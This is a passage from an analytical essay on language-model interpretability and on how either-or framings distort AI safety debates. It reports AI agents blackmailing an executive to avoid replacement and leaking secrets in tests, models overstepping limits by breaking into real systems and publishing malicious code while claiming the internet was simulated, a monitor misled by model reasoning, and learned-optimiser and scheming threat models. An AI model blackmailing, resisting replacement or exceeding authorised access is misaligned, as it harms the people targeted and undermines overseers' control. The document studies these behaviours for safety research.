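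This is planning, because the model represents a later word that shapes the words before it, though the plan covers only one line. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the model evidently followed the altered plan without correcting it. Having both "rabbit" and "habit" active at once resembles the first stage of a search, but the experiment doesn't show that the model tries out a line for each and compares them.

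The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, their tools may have missed the features, or the model may have improvised. The results show that a language model can plan beyond the next word, but not that Haiku always plans its rhymes. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) have since proposed much simpler tests in *What's the plan?* and applied them to rhyming and question answering. These tests should make it easier to find out how common such planning is.

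### A reflex or a short plan?

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments on Leela can't determine whether it truly plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. A sceptic might say that Leela has learned from a vast number of games that a certain arrangement of pieces calls for a knight sacrifice, and that it represents the later rook move as part of that pattern. This would explain the successful probe, and perhaps even the patching results.

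The useful difference is whether the network can recombine the steps. A network that plans in a few fixed steps can reuse the same parts in new combinations, while a reflex tied to a whole arrangement of pieces works only if the network has learned that arrangement. Cruz found some reuse of this kind. The attention head that links a player's first and second moves also helps link later moves if the squares are related in a similar way. But the head matters most when checkmate is near, so the reuse isn't fully general.

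The two accounts also predict different failures:

| How the network chooses | Unfamiliar position, short plan | Plan much longer than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexes tied to whole positions | Usually fails | Fails unless the position is familiar |
| Planning in a few fixed steps | Usually works | Fails beyond some length |
| Search with no fixed limit | Works | Works, given enough time |

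In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million weights to copy Stockfish's moves. They first removed every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, nearly as high a share as the 58.8% it solved of ordinary puzzles. If it had only learned reactions to whole positions, it should have done much worse on the unfamiliar ones.

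The results were less clear in Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting places. The network's rating on Lichess was about the same as in ordinary chess (1571 and 1550). But in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people also rely on familiar patterns and openings, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. If so, part of the network's strength came from patterns that didn't transfer.

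The network came last in Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. This result is weak evidence about whether the network plans. Black wins at Horde by capturing all of White's pieces, but the network's input doesn't indicate that the aim has changed, so even a perfect planner for ordinary chess might lose.

Sokoban provides the best evidence on longer plans. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network only on 10×10 levels, then adapted it to larger boards and tested it on long zig-zag corridors. It solved every corridor up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, however many extra computing steps it had. This matches the table's prediction for planning with a limited reach. The method itself could handle longer paths. In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable, and the network solved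 a 40×40 level.

A similar test for language models could use poems in which alternate lines rhyme. If features for the last word of the fourth line were active before the model began the third line, and changing those features changed the fourth line, the model would be planning at least one whole line ahead, across a line with a different rhyme.

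## How can a mixture of mechanisms be described and tested?

The chess network Leela finds a winning sacrifice and then plays a safe move instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining a rough estimate with a small table. Beckmann and Queloz think language models quite generally combine different mechanisms in this way. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that differ greatly in quality, and they sort the better ones into three tiers.

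### Three tiers and a committee

On their account, to understand something is to grasp how it is connected. The tiers differ in what a mechanism connects:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that is active when the bridge comes up in different languages or in a picture. When researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described its own physical form as the bridge.
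- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. It also includes keeping track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. The clock method for modular addition is an example, since it covers thousands of sums that the network had first memorised.

Recitation, word counts and shortcuts are below these tiers. A large model can hold all of these mechanisms, and little in its training forces it to keep only the best one for each task. Beckmann and Queloz compare the output to "the verdict of a gigantic committee of drastically varying expertise", whose members mostly work separately. They cite the loss-curvature results on OLMo-2 as systematic evidence for this view.

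They also conclude that a model's long record of right answers doesn't show whether a sound principle or many shortcuts produced them, which matters for deciding whether to trust the model. People use shortcuts too, but a person who understands a principle can notice when a shortcut conflicts with it and override the shortcut. Models seem to have only scattered checks of this kind, such as features that represent how confident they are.

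That seems right, and it doesn't depend on the word "understanding". Someone who thinks only conscious beings understand anything could accept every mechanism in the three tiers and rename them. The committee comparison is less convincing, because it makes the mechanisms sound more independent than many of them are. In the Sokoban network, for example, each rule extends a path that other rules have already started.

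### Four ways to combine

Mechanisms can combine in at least four ways, and each has a different effect when researchers remove one of them:

| How they combine | Example | Effect of removing one |
|---|---|---|
| They add to the same logits | "Michael Jordan" and "plays the sport of" both favour "basketball" | The score falls by that mechanism's contribution |
| The input switches between them | Othello-GPT seems to use its board for most of the game and a shortcut near the end | Errors appear on some inputs only |
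| One suppresses another | A model's knowledge about pilots competes with its circuit for syllogisms | Some answers may improve |
| One builds on another | Othello-GPT's local rules work out the board it uses to choose moves | Whatever builds on it fails too |

A network can combine the same two mechanisms in more than one way. The model that learned false sums stored its exceptions as corrections to a calculation, so the exceptions depended on the calculation and also overrode its result.

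Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, developed a way to tell some of these combinations apart. They distinguished connections that add their effects (ADDER), connections that are all needed (AND), and connections where any one is enough (OR). One of their tasks for GPT-2 small was to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

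Most searches for circuits start with a normal run and damage one connection at a time. This finds the AND and ADDER connections but can miss the OR ones, because when one is damaged another still produces the same effect. The researchers also started from a run on an altered prompt and restored one connection at a time, which finds the OR and ADDER connections but can miss the AND ones. They classified a connection as an ADDER if both searches found it. The OR connections they found came almost entirely from components with the same function, while the AND connections usually came from components with different functions. If a search keeps too many connections, it will misclassify some ADDERs as one of the other types.

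### When either mechanism is enough

Suppose three networks do sums using a memorised table and a method of calculation. In network A, the table and the calculation each cover every sum. In network B, the table contains only single-digit sums and the calculation combines them, so the network needs both. In network C, each mechanism handles half the sums. Here is how many sums they get right when researchers switch the mechanisms off:

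| Still working | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Table only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Calculation only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured share of network A's accuracy that comes from calculation depends on which mechanism we switch off first. If we switch off the calculation first, accuracy doesn't change, so the calculation's share seems to be zero. If we switch off the table first and then the calculation, accuracy falls from 100% to zero at the second step, so the calculation's share seems to be 100%. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, but it also gives 50% for networks B and C, and these networks would behave very differently if someone damaged the table. "What share of this is reasoning?" is therefore a poor question even when it has a numerical answer.

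Real networks contain spare parts of this kind. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 that do little on the Mary and John task until someone disables the heads that normally supply the name, and then take over. A researcher who disabled only the main heads would underestimate how much those heads normally contribute.

Yavuz (2026) looked for alternatives more thoroughly in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using two-step questions. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activity with activity from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This often made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar".

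A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Across three small models, replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, replacing either of two non-overlapping subsets alone had the same effect. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer, perhaps because a smaller change was then enough.

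### Why a mixture isn't a point on a spectrum

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, wrote in 2024 that there is "a continuous spectrum" between reusing learned program templates and actual reasoning. This view is better than an either-or question and may well be right about a single method. A model could put new numbers into a memorised method for solving ax + b = c, adapt the method to a slightly different equation, or assemble a method it has never seen, with no obvious point at which it stops using a template.

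A model that recites half its answers and works out the other half differs from one that partly recites and partly works out every answer. Only the second is halfway along a spectrum between the two mechanisms, though both models may rely on each mechanism equally on average. To predict whether the first model will get a particular question right, we need to know which mechanism it will use for that question.

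Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a model's internal activity governs the balance between reasoning and memory. They found this direction by taking the difference between the model's average activity on questions that call for reasoning, such as maths problems, and its average activity on questions that call for memory. They also had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each of a large set of questions needs. In Llama3-8B, the ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with how far the activity lay along the direction. Programming tasks lay near the middle, which Hong and colleagues interpret as a sign that those tasks need both abilities.

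They then pushed the activity along the line. Pushing it towards reasoning raised Llama3-8B's score on one set of reasoning questions from 24.2% to 33.5%, and pushing it the other way raised its score on a set of memory questions from 41.1% to 48.3%. Many of the other gains, especially in other models, were much smaller.

These results show that the direction affects performance, but they are weak evidence that it measures how a model gets its answers. GPT-4o rated the questions, but a model may recall the answer to a question that calls for reasoning. Hong and colleagues suspect this happened with a popular set of maths problems, because pushing the model's activity away from reasoning hurt performance less on the original problems than on versions with changed numbers. A task's position in the middle is also ambiguous, since the task could need both abilities or resemble neither group.

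*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 reasoning questions and 200 factual ones of similar length. A single direction separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But a classifier that used only the words in the questions scored 0.99, so the direction may largely reflect the different vocabulary of maths problems and trivia.

Nabi also examined a version of the model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. A single direction again separated the groups perfectly, but its cosine with the old direction averaged 0.45, where 1 would mean no change and 0 would mean a right angle. Nabi did not intervene on the model, so this doesn't refute the earlier steering results, but it does make it risky to find such a direction once and assume it will always measure reasoning.

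### More than one explanation can fit

Researchers who agree on what counts as a good explanation may still find several that qualify. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can narrow it down to one value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense.

Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on, or it can check for "only the first" and "only the second" separately and accept either.

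The network was small enough for an exhaustive search. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly alone, and each circuit had, on average, about 536 valid logic-gate interpretations. They also took two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for places in the network that matched them. Both matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five made the problem worse, raising the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so it is hard to predict from this experiment how bad the problem is for them.

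In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the Mary and John task, penalising overlap with circuits they had already found. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. With the rest of the model switched off, each circuit favoured the right name every time. They conclude that such a circuit is one valid mechanism among many, and that researchers should stop presenting it as the mechanism for the task.

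Unlike the two mechanisms in network A, these circuits don't back each other up. When the researchers removed either one, the rest of GPT-2 chose the right name only about 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though nearly all of the other circuit was still there. Switching off most of a model creates a new, much smaller network, so the search may have found two small networks that can do the task rather than two processes that GPT-2 normally runs side by side.

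It may not matter that an explanation isn't unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different quantities but make the same predictions. There is likewise little reason to choose between two explanations of a network if they make the same predictions for every input and intervention that anyone cares about. If their predictions differ for some input or intervention, researchers can test it. Some conclusions hold under every explanation that fits the evidence. For example, any account of the model that learned false sums has to include something stored for those sums.

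### What to ask about a mixture

It is more useful to ask which inputs each mechanism matters for. Standard methods for finding circuits can't show this, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). They average each component's importance over all the examples of a task and return one circuit, whether or not the model handles every example in the same way. Newell warned psychologists against the same kind of averaging.

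Looking at examples one at a time helps, but the mechanism a researcher finds depends on the size of the parts studied. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs are fairly consistent across examples of a task, but look much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary a lot between examples. The choice of part size could therefore lead a researcher to think the model has one mechanism for everything or a new one for every question.

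Researchers should also test what happens when they remove the mechanisms one at a time and together, because removing them only one at a time would make both mechanisms in network A look useless.

Errors are informative because mechanisms that give the same answers on easy cases often fail in different ways. For example, many of Leela's mistakes involved sacrifices, which pointed to its preference for safe moves.

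The balance between mechanisms can change during training. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered grokking after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run. Anyone who had tested the network's answers just before the holiday would have concluded that it could only memorise. Training can also shift the balance towards memorisation, as happened when a model that could already add later learned false sums.

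### Is "it's a mixture" an empty answer?

Any result could be called a mixture. Beckmann and Queloz come close to using the word this loosely when they offer the five frequencies of the modular addition network as a glimpse of their motley mix. If every frequency counts as a separate mechanism, then any network with more than one working part is a mixture, and calling it one is uninformative.

The claim that a network uses a mixture of mechanisms becomes testable when it names them. Partway through training, Nanda and colleagues' network used both memorisation and the clock method, so it was true that the network both memorised and calculated. By the end of training the network was hardly a mixture, and the same claim was close to false.

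A claim about how mechanisms combine can also prove false. If the effects of several neurons add up, changing them all at once should have an effect equal to the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. Yavuz found that this held almost exactly for one group of neurons, but for the two-step questions, changing several neurons together typically had only about 80% of the summed effect.

Some either-or questions are still good ones, and Yavuz's other experiment provides an example. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. This could mean either that the 12 neurons store or carry the answer, or that they supply a signal that is the same for every question and that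 the model needs in order to answer at all.

Researchers can test the two possibilities by replacing the neurons' activity with activity from another capital question. The preference for Paris should weaken if the neurons carry information about Paris, but barely change if they supply a constant signal. Yavuz made this swap and the preference hardly changed, even when the other question had a different correct option. The neurons' activity was also nearly constant across questions, so the signal was generic, at least for these questions.

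The same kind of swap had the opposite result for the two-step questions. Swapping in activity from unrelated questions disrupted the answers, so those neurons did carry information specific to the question.

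## How do two-option framings distort arguments about AI safety?

People arguing about AI safety often infer how dangerous a model is from a label for its mechanism. They may stop worrying about a model because they have decided it is a pattern-matcher, or expect it to scheme because they have decided it is a planner. Both inferences need several more premises, which people seldom state.

### "It only matches patterns, so it can't be dangerous"

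Written out in full, the reassuring argument goes like this:

1. A language model only matches patterns.
2. Anything that only matches patterns has no goals.
3. Anything without goals can't do serious harm.
4. So a language model can't do serious harm.

The first premise is false if "matching patterns" means reciting text or counting words. If the phrase covers everything a network does, the premise is true but rules nothing out.

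The second premise fails because a pattern can include the pursuit of a goal. The Sokoban network gets boxes onto targets using rules that each respond to a small patch of the board. Human writing is also full of people pursuing goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) strongly criticise claims that AI systems already scheme, but they accept that training data describe how people deceive others and gain power, and that models could copy and generalise those strategies.

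The third premise is the weakest. A computer worm has no desires, but it can still shut down a hospital. The harm a model can do depends on what it can access, how capable it is and how often it goes wrong, and none of these requires it to want anything.

A narrower argument is more promising. A model that couldn't keep pursuing a goal over many steps would be unlikely to carry out a long plan against people trying to stop it. But this argument depends on whether the model lacks that specific ability, and calling it a pattern-matcher is not evidence that it does.

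### "It plans, so it will scheme"

The alarming argument has more steps:

1. The model has a world model and plans ahead.
2. Anything that does this has a coherent goal, which it pursues in every situation.
3. That goal probably differs from what its developers intended.
4. A planner with such a goal will hide it until it can act on it.
5. So the model will scheme.

The first premise is true of some networks in a modest sense. But a world model doesn't always come with a coherent goal. Othello-GPT has a world model, but it learned only to name legal moves, so it isn't trying to win. Claude 3.5 Haiku does plan when it writes a poem, but its goal of ending a line with "rabbit" lasts only for that line.

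The fact that a model plans doesn't imply that its goal differs from the intended one, because whether the goals differ depends on how the model was trained. There are still good reasons to worry that they will differ. Summerfield and colleagues point to a large literature on models that exploit badly specified rewards.

To hide a goal, the model must also represent that people are testing or training it, have a goal that concerns what happens afterwards, and expect good behaviour now to help later. If, purely for illustration, premises 2, 3 and 4 each have a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the conclusion has a 12.5% chance, given the first premise. That would be alarming, but it would not justify the word "will" in the conclusion.

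### Networks that search for ways to meet an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a more careful version of this worry. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone can't show whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search for a way to do that was carried out by its designer, not by the cap.

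Training is a search through possible weights. It may produce a network of heuristics, or a network that does its own searching, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the training objective. In their example, a network learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody can tell which until they test it in a maze with a blue door.

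A network of heuristics can make the same mistake, since "walk towards red" could be a simple reflex. The two kinds of network differ in how competently they pursue the wrong thing. A reflex may get stuck at the first obstacle, while a search can find a way round it, perhaps one that nobody saw in training.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy calculation to explain why training might favour search. Suppose a network faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. It can spend them on tuning heuristics, in which case the N situations have to share them. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search that supplies x bits afresh in every situation. Each situation then gets

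(P − f(x))/N + x

With P = 1,000 and a search that costs ten times what it supplies, so that f(x) = 10x, each situation gets:

| | 2 kinds of situation | 100 kinds of situation |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics only (x = 0) | 500 bits | 10 bits |
| Search only (x = 100) | 100 bits | 100 bits |

Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, but it gives a reason to expect more search as developers train networks on more varied tasks. They also thought it plausible that a network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Leela's look-ahead and limited search partly support this.

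But they acknowledge that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition. In a footnote, they say that they assume search leads to coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this. The networks that researchers have since taken apart make the assumption look shaky:

- A search may have no separate objective. The Sokoban network's preference for short paths is a side effect of how it builds them, so it isn't written down in one place where someone could inspect or correct it.
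- A search may not reach far, as the same network's failures in long corridors showed.
- A search may not control the output, as Leela's unplayed sacrifices showed.

It is therefore more useful to ask what a network searches over, how far ahead it looks, what determines which option it chooses, and what can overrule that choice. A search over commands on a company's servers might threaten people in a way that a search over rhymes can't.

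Partial search can still be harmful, because a system that looks only one step ahead may reach a distant goal, just as a walker in fog can reach the top of a hill by always stepping upwards. Hubinger and colleagues also expected learned optimisers to be more likely in systems that can save and recall intermediate results. Reasoning models do this in their chain of thought, so a model with a short internal search may be able to write out a much longer one.

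### Role-play or real misalignment?

People who accept that a model misbehaved in a test often disagree about whether it was really misaligned or only playing a part. The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company. In the main version, its instructions were to serve American interests. It then read that the company was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair.

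Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Llama 4 Maverick in none. When the researchers removed the conflict over goals and left only the threat of replacement, Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 stopped. When they removed the threat as well, no model blackmailed anyone.

The researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave, and closed off the harmless ways of reaching the goal. They acknowledge a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because an affair mentioned in a story usually matters to the plot. They had not seen this kind of misbehaviour in real deployments.

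Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace went through recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming likewise rely too much on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe results in language that assumes the models have intentions.

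They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being violent. Many of these tests give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes follows the wrong one. As a good control, they suggest setting up the same conflict over a harmless choice, such as which dessert to recommend. If the model follows the wrong goal just as often, the сinister result is due more to the test's story than to the model.

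One of Anthropic's follow-up tests produced a result that fits whether or not Claude Opus 4 was role-playing when it blackmailed. The researchers told the model to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This seems to count against role-play, since a model that misbehaved because it recognised a fiction should have blackmailed more often when it stated that it was being tested. But an actor absorbed in a part would also insist that the scene was real, and the researchers didn't control which of the two the model stated.

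Another test bears on whether the models were simply following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues argue that models that can scheme but have no tendency to are much less worrying, because "you can tell them what to do". When Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. A separate ban on disclosing confidential information reduced the rate of leaks to a rival company only from 96% to 75%. Instructions therefore reduced the harmful behavior but fell far short of preventing it, at least when the prompt also gave the model a conflicting goal.

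Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that scheming versus instruction-following is a false dichotomy, since a model might scheme in order to follow an instruction. They reply that such behavior is considerably less worrying and shouldn't be called scheming. The first claim is fair, but the second is only about wording. Changing the word doesn't help the executive who receives the threat, because he is being blackmailed whether the model is playing the role of Alex or has its own aims.

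The description still matters, because it affects how often to expect the behaviour and what to do about it:

| Likely cause | Where to expect it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt reads like a story that leads to blackmail | Situations that resemble such stories | Train the model to keep to its normal role, and limit what it can access |
| Two instructions conflict | Wherever operators set strong goals carelessly | Make clear which instruction takes priority |
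| The model has an aim that it carries between situations | Anywhere that offers an opportunity, above all where nobody is watching | Change the training, and monitor what the model does |

All three causes could operate in one model. The actor comparison is also less reassuring for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent with an email program can send real emails whatever role the model is playing.

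### Will failures be plots or accidents?

Another two-option question is whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned it into something they could measure. If a model attempts the same question many times, its average squared error splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

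Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. Here are some examples where the right answer is 10:

| Two attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
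| 10 and 14 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

They used versions of this formula for multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and for programming tasks, where they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights.

The clearest result was that errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more scattered.

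Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved more at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably.

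Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They don't see this as reassuring, because if models mostly learn the objective they are trained on, it matters even more that developers choose the right one.

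Reading the study as reassurance is risky. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 8 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this measure, and asks why a model with tiny errors that are mostly variance should be any less able to pursue a harmful goal.

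The measure also compares separate attempts, so it doesn't show whether a model is consistent within one attempt. A burglar may pick a different house every night and still plan each burglary carefully. Long reasoning may also be a sign that the model was uncertain between answers, rather than the cause of the variation between attempts.

Another objection in the same critique is that the study comes close to assuming there are no deceptive schemers. A schemer that consistently brought about the wrong outcome would in principle show up as bias, but one that behaved well whenever it might be in a test would make no errors for the formula to divide. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only tasks with a well-defined right answer, and that they don't think the training objectives for those tasks were badly specified. The study is therefore good evidence about how 2025 models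 failed at hard questions, but weak evidence about hidden goals.

### An exercise on the real internet

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The company later found a fourth incident. In September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, whose detailed account of the models' behaviour doesn't fit a choice between equipment failure and a plotting AI.

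Each model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a piece of secret information. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish malicious code on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It spent many hours and dozens of steps trying to register an account, including looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. After it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet it was using was simulated.

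Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models said they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. But during the incident, the model had clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

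The researchers also replayed parts of the incidents with changes, to see what would make each model stop:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real | It mentioned this far more often but went ahead about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
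| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a real business | It still acted against the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm ban from the operator | 0% |

The configuration error explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 kept going for hours and explained away repeated warnings. A hidden plot doesn't explain the incidents either. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything, and a clear enough prohibition or statement of fact usually stopped the models. An early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work.

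Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. A kind of momentum may be part of the cause. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic also found hints in the model's internal activity that it represented the internet as real while writing that it was fake. The company treats these hints as weak evidence because one of its tools can produce made-up explanations. It is also judging its own models, though it has signed an agreement with the evaluator METR for an independent investigation.

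Each of the two simple descriptions would have led to an incomplete remedy. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the harm in these tests but left the models just as reckless. Looking only for secret aims would have missed the behaviour, because the models had none. Anthropic is cutting off internet access and also training models on impossible tasks where the only rewarded response is to stop.

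### What can tests and circuits assure?

Anthropic had audited these models before release but did not notice how severe their misalignment was. It had never tried a security exercise that could not be solved within the rules and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The same problem can arise whenever a model's behaviour comes from a mixture of mechanisms, because one mechanism may produce good behaviour on every test input while another takes over in conditions that the test leaves out.

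More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent runs, we can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs, because a model with a higher rate would probably have been caught:

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

But that holds only for situations drawn from the same mix as the tests. For example, a network that has solved 3,000 mazes with red doors may still ignore a blue door.

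Examining a network's internals helps, but finding a sound circuit shows only that the network can do something the right way, not that the circuit governs what it does elsewhere. Leela's look-ahead is sound in the positions where the network goes on to play the wrong move. Mythos 5 could recognise a real system when asked about one piece of evidence, but that ability didn't control its actions. Likewise, a circuit for deception might have little influence on what the model does in practice.

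A stronger safety case would therefore include the other mechanisms that can affect the same decision and the conditions under which each one determines it. The most useful tests put those mechanisms in conflict. For the models in the incidents, such tests would make the task impossible to complete without violating a restriction, then vary how clearly the instructions state the restriction and how long ago the model read them.

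Developers can also add protections that work regardless of the mechanism. An isolated test environment contains a reckless model and a scheming one equally well, but a monitor that relies on the model's explanations does not protect equally well against both. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

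### In defence of sharp categories

Researchers who use sharper categories have good replies to these objections. Those worried about learned optimisers can argue that we should prepare for pure optimisers even if today's networks are mixtures. Developers are working hard to make models that finish long and varied tasks, and the toy calculation suggests that such tasks favour search. Training can also change the balance. None of the eight standard Claude models that Anthropic tested attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards attacked it in 38% of runs.

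Summerfield and colleagues could add that vague categories let ape-language research go wrong. If any bad behaviour counts as partly scheming, no experiment can show that a model isn't scheming. With a strict definition, which requires a goal that nobody instructed the model to pursue, researchers can test the claim that a model is scheming and perhaps reject it.

A company has to either release a model or hold it back, even if the mechanisms inside the model don't fit neatly into two categories. It may reasonably hold the model back because of a 5% chance that it has a coherent hidden goal, without believing that it actually has one.

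These replies justify using "learned optimiser" and "scheming" as hypotheses about a particular model, but they don't justify inferring either because the model plans, or ruling either out because it uses heuristics. Direct evidence of scheming would be a model pursuing the same uninstructed aim in unrelated tasks, and concealing it more when it has reason to think someone is watching.

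## How do two-option framings distort capability forecasts?

Knowing whether a language model retrieves or reasons isn't enough to forecast what it will be able to do, because either mechanism could work on a narrow or a wide range of problems. Yet some people argue that a model only retrieves, so progress will stall once problems stop resembling the training data. Others argue that a model truly reasons, so it will soon do any job that people do by thinking.

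Suppose a model can do arithmetic only by looking up entries in a 200-entry table, which gives the result of adding any two digits with or without a carry. The model can't add 36 and 59 if it has to answer at once. If it can write down its working one column at a time, it can add numbers of any length, even though it still looks up every step in the same table. Conversely, a model with a flawless method of addition can't do a company's accounts if it can't find the invoices.

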